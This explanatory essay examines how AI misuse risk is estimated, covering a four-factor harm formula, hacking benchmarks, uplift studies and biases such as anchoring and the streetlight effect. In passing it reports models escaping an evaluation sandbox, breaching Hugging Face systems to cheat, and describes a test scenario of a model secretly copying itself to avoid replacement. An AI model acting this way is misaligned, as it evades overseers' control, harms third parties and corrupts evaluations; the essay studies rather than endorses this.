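# Streetlight effects and anchoring on measurable capability in AI risk estimates

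## What goes into an estimate of AI misuse risk

AI misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use an artificial intelligence model to cause harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks, defrauding companies or developing biological weapons. AI companies estimate it when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and governments do so when deciding what to require of those companies. The record of serious harm done with AI is still short, so both rely heavily on tests of what the models can do.

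A common test of this kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare what AI models can do. Cybench, a benchmark for hacking skill, has 40 exercises like those in competitions where teams break into deliberately vulnerable software. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, solved about 20 per cent of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later that year, solved about 60 per cent. That is a large change in the models, but it is much less clear whether it should raise an estimate of the harm that people will do with them, and by how much.

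### Capability, intent and uplift

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help with, something that could cause serious harm. It may use a benchmark, but its purpose is narrower. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. On that view, evaluators should specify the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources the actor already has, the bottleneck the model removes, the resulting change in speed, scale or required expertise, the human and physical obstacles that remain, and any benefit to defenders. A biology exam score alone does not establish any of these.

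Even a well-designed evaluation measures only the potential for harm. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological hazards and stated that actual harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting in which the model runs and any filter on its output.

Threat actors are people, groups or states that might use AI to cause harm. Their intent is what they want to do, including which target and method they choose. The corresponding term for an AI model is propensity, which is what the model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A model that could write malicious code but refuses nearly every request for it has the capability but a low propensity. Propensity can also lead to harm that no threat actor wanted. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated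 test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. An estimate of misuse excludes such cases because it covers only attacks that someone decided to carry out.

Uplift is the increase in a threat actor's success, speed or reach that comes from using AI. To quantify uplift, an analyst needs a baseline, which is the estimated risk, or the value of one factor in it, without AI assistance. The most direct method is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others attempt it without, for example using only an internet search. The result depends heavily on the task. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models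 from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. The two results are compatible because laboratory work requires more than a written protocol.

Finally, defender response means the changes that potential victims, developers and authorities make as a threat grows, such as patching software, tightening a model's safeguards or arresting a gang. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), cover all of these factors. They define risk as a composite of a harm's probability and magnitude, and they attribute misuse risk partly to the model and partly to malicious actors' motivations, resources and constraints and to society's defences.

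### A formula with four factors

An analyst can combine these considerations by multiplying four numbers:

R = N × A × P × H

R is the expected harm per year from one type of attack. N is the number of threat actors who attempt it, A is the number of attempts each actor makes per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from each success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four factors. It separates N from A because AI could affect them differently. AI could raise N by making attacks more likely to succeed, which gives more people a reason to attempt them, and it could raise A by speeding up each attacker's work.

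Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year to extort money from small companies. Five per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. Then

100 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $50 million a year.

This is the baseline, with no AI involved. If AI doubled P to 0.10 and changed nothing else, the expected harm would be $100 million, and the marginal risk, the part that AI adds, would be $50 million. Doubling the number of groups instead would have the same effect, and halving the number of groups would cancel the doubling of P. A given percentage error in N distorts the estimate as much as the same percentage error in P. However, P is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so raising it could multiply the baseline harm by at most 20, to $1 billion a year, whereas N, A and H have no such mathematical limit.

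P is usually itself a product. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so an analyst can multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the earlier ones succeeding. In the base case, the steps might be getting into the company's network (0.5), taking control of its files (0.5) and doing so before anyone intervenes (0.2), which gives 0.05. An AI model that made the first two steps certain would raise P to 0.2 and the expected harm to $200 million. It could not raise P further without also helping with the third step, however well it scored on tests of the first two. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise says that public safety harms often require a chain of tasks, only some of which a model's capabilities help with, and that existing barriers such as controls on dangerous materials may affect the real risk more than the model does.

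The estimate also needs a term for access to the model. A threat actor gains nothing from a model that they cannot obtain or that will not help them, so access multiplies the uplift, but not the baseline, because attackers already had other tools. Suppose AI would double P from 0.05 to 0.10, but only in the 40 per cent of attempts where the attacker gets past the safeguards or finds a model without any. The average P is then 0.05 + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.07, and the expected harm is $70 million, compared with $100 million with full access. Murray and colleagues describe an access multiplier in their cyber report but omit it from the calculations, reasoning that determined actors could get round the safeguards of the time.

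A knowledge test does not measure this multiplier. When Jin and colleagues repeatedly pressured their twelve models to reveal hazardous information, models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted. Knowledge scores alone therefore overstate the risk from a model that scores high but refuses to provide the information.

Defender response has no separate letter because it can affect every factor. Arrests lower N, seizing attackers' servers lowers A, patches lower P, and good backups lower H. It also depends on the threat, since companies spend more on security after a wave of attacks than before one. An estimate that holds everything but AI capability constant assumes that defenders carry on as before, even if the analyst doesn't say so. Murray and colleagues state this assumption, and leave new defences out of their cyber models because they expect attackers to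 adopt AI faster than defenders.

### Where the numbers come from

The four factors draw on different kinds of evidence, and a benchmark does not bear on them equally.

| Factor | Base case | Usual evidence | What a benchmark can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, number of actors | 100 | Threat intelligence, law enforcement records, security firms' counts of active groups | Indirect: easier attacks may attract newcomers |
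| A, attempts per actor per year | 10 | Incident data, case studies of particular groups | Indirect: faster work may allow more attempts |
| P, probability of success | 0.05 | Past attacks; for AI assistance, also capability tests and uplift studies | Direct: whether a model can carry out particular steps |
| H, harm per success | $1 million | Victims' reported losses, ransom payments, recovery costs | Indirect: attackers may be able to reach richer targets |

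Much of this evidence is poor even for attacks that do not involve AI. Attackers do not publish how many of them there are or how often they try, and what they do reveal is mostly about their successes. Victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can report only the attacks they noticed. Murray and colleagues found little data on actors and attempts, and few figures for success at each step of an attack by type of attacker and defender. The baseline value of P is therefore hardly more reliable than that of N.

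Evaluators can produce new evidence about how AI changes P whenever they like. A benchmark task resembles a step in an attack because a model either completes it or fails. Nobody can run a comparable test to find out how many criminal groups will exist next year.

Converting a benchmark score into a probability still requires judgement. A Cybench score is the share of exercises solved, while P is the share of real attempts that succeed against defended targets, so tripling the score need not triple P. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to the uplift in a risk factor. They asked cybersecurity experts to estimate that connection for all four factors, since a more capable model might bring in new attackers or larger ransoms as well as make each attempt more likely to succeed. This is a legitimate use of a benchmark, but each indirect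 effect adds an assumption about what people will do with the capability.

### Why benchmarks are attractive evidence

An analyst who has to estimate four numbers and has recent, well-documented data on one of them will naturally use that data as much as possible. With benchmarks, an evaluator can repeat the test under the same conditions and check a surprising result. The evaluator can also compare models that face the same tasks under the same scoring rule, which is almost never possible with incident reports. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) names scale and consistency across models as the strengths of tests that a machine can grade. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union.

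Cost also affects the choice of evidence. Murray and colleagues regard uplift studies and red-teaming (in which experts try to elicit harmful behaviour from a model) as more comprehensive than benchmarks. But both are expensive, and their results apply to one model, which a newer one soon replaces. Rerunning a benchmark on the newer model costs little. NIST, the U.S. standards agency, likewise recommends automated benchmarks to organisations short of time, expertise or money in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, while noting that such benchmarks cannot meet every aim of evaluation.

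Developers can run a benchmark before release, while they can still delay the model or strengthen its safeguards, whereas incident reports arrive after the damage. A benchmark also allows estimates about models that do not yet exist, because an analyst can ask experts what would happen if a future system solved its hardest tasks.

These are good reasons to collect benchmark scores, but they justify using the scores to estimate harm only to the extent that the tasks resemble what attackers have to do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score rather than what they wanted to know. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cautions that cheap early benchmarks may suggest a dangerous capability that more rigorous and realistic tests do not confirm.

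Critics argue that analysts let capability, the factor they can measure, drive their estimate of the overall risk, and leave their values for the number of attackers, their choice of targets and the reaction of defenders close to where they started. They attribute this to the streetlight effect (searching where data are easy to get) and anchoring (adjusting too little from a number one has been shown), among other familiar errors of judgement. Their opponents argue that capability is the factor AI demonstrably changes, and that analysts who play it down in favour of claims about intent are replacing a quantity they can test with one that no observation could prove wrong.

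## Three ways available numbers can distort a judgement

Easily available numbers can mislead an analyst in three ways, each with a different cause. The streetlight effect is searching where data are easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. It can leave gaps in the evidence even if everyone interprets that evidence correctly. Anchoring is adjusting an estimate too little from a number one has been shown. Quantification fixation is giving an attribute more weight because it is expressed as a number. It can distort how people trade attributes off against each other even when they understand each one perfectly well.

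The extortion example shows that these errors can occur separately. Suppose the number of criminal groups is the most uncertain of its four factors. Analysts who then commission another hacking benchmark show the streetlight effect. Analysts are anchored if they start from a model's benchmark score of 60 per cent and lower it only to 30 per cent when the evidence about real companies supports a success rate of 10 per cent. Now suppose a test shows that the success rate has doubled, while an intelligence report describes in words how about half the groups have disbanded. The two changes cancel out. Analysts show quantification fixation if they still raise their estimate because only the success rate came as a figure. A reliable count of the groups would fill the gap in the evidence, but it would not help an analyst who is anchored on the benchmark score.

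These errors matter because decisions about releasing models depend partly on such scores (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described benchmarks as at best a proxy for the risk in question and advised evaluators not to rely too heavily on quantitative tests as the primary layer of risk assessment.

### The streetlight effect

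The streetlight effect takes its name from an old joke. A policeman sees a drunk man looking for his keys under a street lamp and asks whether he dropped them there. The man says he dropped them in the park, but he is looking here because this is where the light is. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan called this "the principle of the drunkard's search" in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964).

Unlike the man in the joke, who knows where he lost his keys, researchers usually don't know where the answer is, so it can make sense to begin where searching is easy. This is a mistake only if the effort saved doesn't make up for the lower chance of finding the answer. Even then, it may be sensible for the searcher but bad for everyone else who needs the result.

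*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024), an economics working paper that has not gone through peer review, models this conflict. In the model, several people choose among projects of unknown value over two rounds. The results of the first round become public before the second, and people who choose the same project each receive its full value.

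The effect appears in the paper's example of five people and five projects. Each project has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 0, a 10 per cent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 15. If nobody knows any project's value at the start, each person tries a different project and earns 3.6 on average. There is a 67 per cent chance that at least one project is worth 15. In the second round everyone can switch to the best project, which is worth 11.0 on average, so each person expects about 14.6 in total.

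Suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project is worth 6. Choosing it in both rounds guarantees 12. Someone who explores in the first round instead gives up 2.4 on average (6 − 3.6), but has a 20 per cent chance of finding a project worth 9 more than the known one, which adds 1.8 to her expected second-round payoff. Since the expected loss is larger than the expected gain, everyone chooses the known project. Nobody finds a project worth 15, and each person gets 12 instead of 14.6.

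Her exploration would have been worth 1.8 to each of the five people, or 9 to the group, at a cost of 2.4. But she would have borne the whole cost and received only a fifth of the benefit. Economists call this free-riding, where everyone wants the information but prefers that somebody else bear the cost of getting it. The streetlight effect therefore need not be a psychological bias, since it arises in this model even though no one reasons badly or receives false data.

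Hoelzemann and colleagues then tested the model on 180 participants in an online experiment. Groups of five searched five mountains for gems. Each mountain had a 60 per cent chance of holding a topaz, 20 per cent a ruby and 20 per cent a diamond, the most valuable gem. In some rounds the experimenters revealed the contents of one mountain at the start. When they revealed a ruby, groups explored much less and earned about 5 per cent less than in rounds that began with no information. In rounds where at least one mountain held a diamond, groups with no initial information always found one, while groups shown a ruby did so only 46 per cent of the time. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect, since people avoided that mountain and explored the others.

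The economists also looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in the search for genes that cause human diseases. They compared diseases for which the best gene found before 2000 was moderately promising with diseases for which early work had found only weak candidates. In their abstract, they report that a moderately promising start made a later breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely. Their main regression on the full sample gives a difference of 11 points and a delay of 1.7 years. The difference was about 17 points among diseases that few scientists studied, but it was not statistically significant among those with the most scientists. Competition also eliminated the effect in the laboratory when only the first person to choose a mountain could profit from it.

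Diseases with moderately promising early leads might be harder to solve. Hoelzemann and colleagues addressed this by using the fact that genes with a counterpart in laboratory mice are cheaper to study. Such genes appeared in the scientific literature 2.6 years earlier than others, so researchers were looking first where it was easier to look, much as in the original joke. Scientists took longer to reach a breakthrough on diseases that happened to have more genes of moderate promise in this group.

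Benchmarks resemble the ruby in Hoelzemann and colleagues' study. They are cheap, public and useful enough that an organisation can justify relying on them. A company would bear the full cost of a long study of how extortion groups choose their victims, while its competitors and several governments could use the published findings for free. This is an analogy, since Hoelzemann and colleagues did not study risk analysis, but it suggests that the shortage of data on threat actors could persist even if every analyst knew about it.

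The streetlight effect would show in how the evidence behind an AI risk estimate changes over time. Capability results would be recent and plentiful, while figures for the number of attackers and attempts would be old or based on guesses. New research money would keep going to capability even though the other factors contributed more to the uncertainty. The estimate could still be honest if the analysts gave wide enough ranges for the factors nobody had studied. It could also be too high or too low, because the missing evidence could move it in either direction.

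### The streetlight charge in writing on AI evaluation

Several writers have accused AI researchers of a streetlight effect, though they don't all mean the same thing. The philosopher Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's talk *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments* was about tests that give a language model a hypothetical scenario and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) develop the argument in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. They suggest that researchers use such questionnaires because they are practical, although agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act, pose the greater danger.

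Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that works inside an AI company and is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model reads a few sentences explaining that it will be replaced and could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent would instead receive a stream of lunch plans, office chat, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about the company's switch to a new version the next day. It would have to work out for itself that the switch meant its own replacement and that it could copy itself. The questionnaire answer may therefore be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and regard the question as open.

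*The Field of AI Alignment*, an online essay about research on giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, claims more broadly that most AI safety researchers and activists choose problems because they are easy, and neglect the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. Another online post, *twitter thread on ai safety evals*, distinguishes questions that researchers can easily study in a laboratory from those that depend on complex real-world conditions, such as a model's economic impact. It raises the concern, without treating it as a firm conclusion, that tests of the model alone are often a poor guide to the second kind of question. Both are opinion pieces, and neither measures how researchers divide their time.

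In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170, or 81 per cent, tested only known risks that the designers had specified in advance, for instance with a fixed list of prompts. Another 33 searched for new forms of risks that researchers already understood, and only two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour. The reviewers observe that most benchmarks use prompts that make measurement easy, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) similarly criticises designers for often building benchmarks from whatever datasets are available. The review doesn't establish that the worst risks lie outside what benchmarks test, and the reviewers treat their hand-coded counts as indicating trends rather than as exact measurements.

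Most of this criticism concerns which tests of a model to use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, for example, want better measurements of propensity. The objection to misuse estimates applies even to a perfectly realistic test, because testing a model does not measure how many people want to attack a hospital. An evaluator who fixed every problem with questionnaires and fixed prompts would still have to look beyond the model for that information.

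### Anchoring

In the classic experiment on anchoring, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, which had no bearing on the answer, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

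A convenient measure of anchoring is the difference between two groups' estimates divided by the difference between their anchors. Here it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 36 per cent. Zero would mean that the anchor had no influence, and 100 per cent would mean that people repeated their anchor.

Professionals are also susceptible to anchoring. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents in Arizona visit a house and value it. All the agents received the same extensive information about the property, except for the asking price, which the researchers varied. The agents valued the house at $67,811 on average when the asking price was $65,900, and at $75,190 when it was $83,900. The anchoring score, which is the difference in valuations divided by the difference in asking prices, was 41 per cent. Students with no experience of the property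 market were only slightly more affected, and they were more willing to admit that the asking price had influenced them.

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) tested German legal professionals in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*. The participants read about a shoplifting case and rolled a pair of dice that the experimenters had loaded to give either 3 or 9. They then considered whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than that number of months. Those who rolled 3 chose an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled 9 chose about eight. The samples in these studies were small, and the defendant was fictional.

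Large replications have reproduced the basic effect. Richard Klein, Kate Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 well-known psychology experiments on 36 groups totalling more than 6,000 participants. All four anchoring questions, about facts such as the population of Chicago and the height of Mount Everest, produced strong effects. The evidence is weaker for how much people will pay or accept. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated an experiment in which an arbitrary price had changed how much money people demanded for listening to an unpleasant noise. They found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Estimating the chance that an attack succeeds is more like estimating a city's population than pricing a noise, so the stronger results are more relevant.

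#### Arbitrary and informative anchors

A number on a wheel is an arbitrary anchor. It carries no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has is an error. An asking price is normally an informative anchor, since sellers know things about their houses that visitors don't. The Arizona agents could not have known that researchers had altered the price, and an agent who ignored it completely would have discarded evidence. The experiment therefore shows that the price influenced the agents and that they were poor judges of its influence, but not that it should have influenced them less.

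A benchmark score is also an informative anchor. If a model goes from solving 20 per cent of a set of hacking exercises to solving 60 per cent, an analyst should probably raise their estimate of how much it could help an attacker. The analyst errs only by adjusting too little from the score when the rest of the evidence supports a different number.

Let *a* be the anchor and *e* the estimate that all the evidence supports, including any evidence the anchor provides. An anchored judgement falls between *a* and *e*. If the anchor is arbitrary, *e* is what the person would have said without seeing it. An informative anchor also changes *e*, so the size of the change in someone's estimate does not measure the error.

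Suppose an analyst puts the success rate of extortion attempts at 0.05, and then learns that a new model solves 60 per cent of the exercises on a hacking benchmark. Once defended networks and other differences between exercises and attacks are taken into account, the evidence supports a rate of 0.10, but the analyst settles on 0.30. The estimate has risen by 0.25, of which 0.05 is justified and 0.20 is the anchoring error. With the other factors unchanged, the expected harm is $300 million a year instead of $100 million. Someone who saw only that the estimate rose after the benchmark result could not tell how much of the rise was justified.

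Anchoring can make an estimate too low just as easily as too high, so critics who complain that benchmarks inflate estimates are describing only one of the two possible errors. An analyst who based an estimate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 20 per cent on Cybench, then nudged it upwards for Claude Sonnet 4.5's 60 per cent, could easily end up below what the evidence supported. A low score on a very hard benchmark could have the same effect if attackers can succeed without solving the hardest problems. An estimate can also be too low if an analyst starts from a count of zero past disasters caused by AI-assisted attacks and adjusts too cautiously for models that did not exist when the count was made.

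The direction of the error is easier to predict in one case, when the available numbers are success rates for the separate steps of a task. Tversky and Kahneman also discuss an experiment in which people could bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red, or seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90 per cent red. Most preferred the seven draws, although the chance of success was 48 per cent (0.9⁷), compared with 50 per cent for the single draw. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the 90 per cent and adjusting too little for the number of draws. An analyst who knows that a model completes each of seven steps in an attack 90 per cent of the time may make the same mistake, although the model completes the whole attack less than half the time if the steps are independent. Scores for separate steps should therefore tend to push estimates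 of the whole attack upwards, unless the analyst multiplies them.

Selective recall is another proposed explanation of anchoring, besides insufficient adjustment. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, argue that people who consider whether a quantity might equal the anchor mostly recall facts consistent with it. If so, an analyst who asks whether attacks will succeed as often as the model solves exercises will think of impressive demonstrations before thinking of attacks that defenders stopped. The analyst might therefore sincerely give many reasons for an anchored estimate of AI risk. The clearest sign of anchoring would be that similar analysts with the same evidence gave different estimates depending on which score they saw first, which researchers can test in expert elicitation studies.

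### Quantification fixation

Anchoring concerns a single quantity, but many decisions about AI, such as which of two models needs stricter safeguards, require people to compare several attributes, only some of which have figures attached. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) tested how people make such comparisons in *Does counting change what counts?*, which reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Quantification fixation, the tendency to give more weight to attributes expressed as numbers, appeared in 20 of the experiments, and the other ruled out a possible explanation for it.

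In the simplest experiment, 1,000 people chose between two hotels. One cost $400 a night and had a rating of 5.0, and the other cost $100 and had a rating of 3.0. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as a row of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as a row of stars. The expensive hotel was chosen by 51.6 per cent of those who saw numerical ratings and 33.0 per cent of those who saw numerical prices.

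The symbols may have been vague. To check this, Chang and colleagues asked 2,000 people which of two employees to promote, one more likely to advance in the company and the other more likely to stay. They told participants which figure each verbal description represented, for example that "almost certain" meant 95 per cent. The share who chose the employee more likely to advance was as follows.

| Attributes shown as numbers | Chose the employee more likely to advance |
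|---|---|
| Both | 27.9% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Likelihood of advancing only | 44.2% |
| Likelihood of staying only | 21.8% |

The difference between the "both" and "neither" conditions was not statistically significant, so numbers as such did not change the preference. It changed when one attribute was given as a number and the other in words. This is the most important result for AI risk, because a typical assessment puts a benchmark percentage next to a sentence about whether criminals are likely to be interested.

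Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how easy numbers are to compare. When they replaced round scores such as 75/100 with awkward ones such as 51/68, the effect weakened. A range of values produced the effect as well as a single figure did, so it did not depend on precision. People also did not say that an attribute was more important when it came as a number. An analyst could therefore sincerely rank intent above capability and still give capability more weight in the final judgement.

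In a representative sample of 602 American adults choosing a charity, the distortion was larger among people who rated themselves as better with numbers and found numbers more useful. Their scores on a short test of numerical ability made no significant difference.

Giving extra weight to a number does not always lead to a worse decision. In one experiment, participants hired a worker and earned money according to how well that worker did in a quiz. They could see each candidate's scores on a maths game and an angle-judging game. The maths score was the better predictor of quiz performance, and participants earned more when it was the score shown as a number. Quantification fixation leads to worse decisions when the attribute with the number is the poorer guide. None of these experiments tests whether benchmark scores are a poorer guide to harm than evidence about attackers.

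In an AI risk estimate, changing which facts are given as numbers would reveal the error. Suppose one committee learns that Model A solves 60 per cent of a hacking benchmark and "few" criminal groups have shown interest in it, while Model B solves 40 per cent and "many" groups have shown interest. A second committee learns that Model A solves "most" of the benchmark and 5 groups have shown interest, while Model B solves "somewhat under half" and 40 groups have shown interest. If both committees know what the words mean and still tend to rank the models differently, the format has affected their judgement.

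Yu and colleagues give an example of how much an unmeasured attribute can matter. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of requests involving self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hateful content. Judged by refusals alone, hateful content looks like a little over twice as large a problem. They then multiplied the share of requests that the model did not refuse by an estimate of how often real users make such requests. The resulting exposure to hateful content was about six times that for self-harm. A reader who saw only the refusal rates would miss most of this difference, because it came from how often users made each kind of request.

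Other writers have noticed a similar tendency without testing it experimentally. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a paper on automated decision systems, warns that evaluators may undervalue considerations that are hard to quantify, such as the dignity of the people affected. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* criticises AI researchers for a "fixation on benchmark scores", but it describes a different problem, in which leaderboards encourage developers to optimise for a score until it no longer measures what it was meant to. Quantification fixation can occur even when the score is accurate and nobody has tried to manipulate it.

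### How far the results carry over to risk analysts

The evidence on quantification fixation comes mostly from people unlike risk analysts. Most of Chang and colleagues' participants were members of the public who took online surveys lasting two or three minutes, often for about 30 cents, and chose between hotels, employees or charities. Many of these choices had no correct answer. An AI company's risk team spends weeks on an assessment, argues about it and has to defend it to other specialists. Chang and colleagues did find the effect when money was at stake, but the sums were small, and the studies did not test experts making decisions in their own field.

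People who choose to work with quantitative risk models might be more prone to this distortion. They are presumably more comfortable with numbers than the average member of the public, and the effect was larger among people who were more comfortable with numbers. But an analyst who writes down a value for every factor and multiplies them has put all the attributes in the same format, which was enough to remove the distortion in the promotion experiment. The risk would return at the next stage, when a manager reads a summary that reports the benchmark results in figures and everything else in prose.

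Anchoring is more likely to apply, because researchers have found it in estate agents and legal professionals making judgements within their own fields. Neither group closely resembles people who estimate AI risk, however. Estate agents get regular feedback from sale prices, whereas someone who estimates the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack may never find out whether the estimate was good, and so has less opportunity to learn to correct for an anchor. But an organisation can require its analysts to make independent estimates before any of them sees a number that might anchor them, an option the estate agents did not have with the asking price.

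The genetics study is the only one of these with evidence from experts' ordinary work over decades. It concerns how scientists chose what to investigate, so it bears on how AI evaluators spend their time and money. It provides no evidence about how an analyst who already has a benchmark score will use it.

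## What capability scores leave out: intent and defender response

An analyst who is free of anchoring and quantification fixation can still misjudge a risk if the evidence covers only part of it. Critics who believe this has happened with AI misuse rely on three premises:

1. The harm depends on what attackers want and how defenders respond, as well as on what the models can do.
2. Benchmarks provide evidence about few of these factors.
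3. Published risk assessments rest mainly on benchmarks.

Critics of AI risk assessments conclude that the assessments give the wrong weights to capability, intent and defender response. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) makes a version of this argument about cybersecurity.

Several factors determine how much harm an AI system causes, and capability benchmarks cover only some of them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. A benchmark identifies a hazard and supplies part of the frequency estimate, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. It does not show how many attackers will use the tool or whom they will target.

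*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes capability evaluation as the dominant method of analysing the risks of frontier models. Twelve developers had published frontier safety policies by April 2026, and nearly all of them require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability in hacking or in helping with weapons of mass destruction. But capability evaluations include expert red-teaming and uplift studies as well as benchmarks. The thresholds are also not estimates of harm, because a company can tighten its safeguards at a given level of capability without any view on how many people would misuse the model.

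Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. An assessment based on capability evidence could still weight the factors correctly if intent and defender response had stayed the same, or if the analysts had judged them well without measurements. The critics also have to show that the missing factors would have changed the result.

### Whether attackers use what models can do

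Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who were at the technology company Cisco, try to show this by asking when attackers adopt AI. They name four factors that make adoption more likely:

- **Cost:** the tool makes an existing operation much cheaper, which matters most to people who attack for money.
- **Scale:** it lets them attack many victims at once.
- **Accessibility:** people with little technical skill can use it.
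- **Evasion:** it helps them get past defences, for example with a scam email that a spam filter lets through.

Evaluators can measure parts of this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compares the leading models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. In 2025 the open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind, and AISI reported in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed. The gap matters for accessibility because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. AISI cautioned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jump in cyber capability.

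Adoption also depends on the attackers' circumstances, which tests of a model don't measure. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and language models write fluent emails cheaply. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit organisation that counts attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop. It attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. The count then stayed roughly stable into 2024.

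If losing free domain names reduced phishing so sharply, writing the emails was probably not what limited it. A test of how well a model writes phishing emails would then measure something attackers could already do. It might even measure the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument by Cormac Herley that scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply.

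These figures are weaker evidence about harm than about the number of attacks. Criminals could have used AI to replace human writers or deceive more people without sending more emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that adoption might be gradual, in which case the increase would come later.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's other historical case is adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a machine-learning system misclassify them. A 2013 paper on the subject had more than 18,000 citations, over 7,700 of them in work on adversarial examples in image classification. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of malicious actors harming a working system with the mathematically optimised versions that researchers study. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask. This is good evidence of a streetlight effect in the choice of research topics. It does not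 show that anyone overestimated the risk, because citation counts don't measure how large researchers thought the risk was.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also ran their own assessment, using 100 requests for technical help an attacker might want, such as how to search a Linux computer's system files for passwords to online services. They phrased the requests without revealing any malicious purpose. Three leading models of the time complied with at least 90 per cent of the requests and answered between 33 and 55 per cent correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, because the help sped up familiar techniques without greatly reducing costs or enabling complete novices to carry out an attack.

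Considering adoption therefore changed the conclusion, as the critics' argument requires. It is harder to say whether it made the conclusion more accurate, because the "moderate" rating was the two researchers' judgement and they did not check it against what attackers later did.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so evaluators should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. They reply that resources are limited and researchers have to set priorities somehow. Both points are reasonable, but an evaluator who had waited for evidence of widespread adoption in early 2025 would have been late.

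### What attackers have done since

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's data on phishing end in 2024, and their description of adoption as low is now out of date. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale campaign of this kind, and adds that suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen sells cyber-defence services, so it has an interest in emphasising the threat. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

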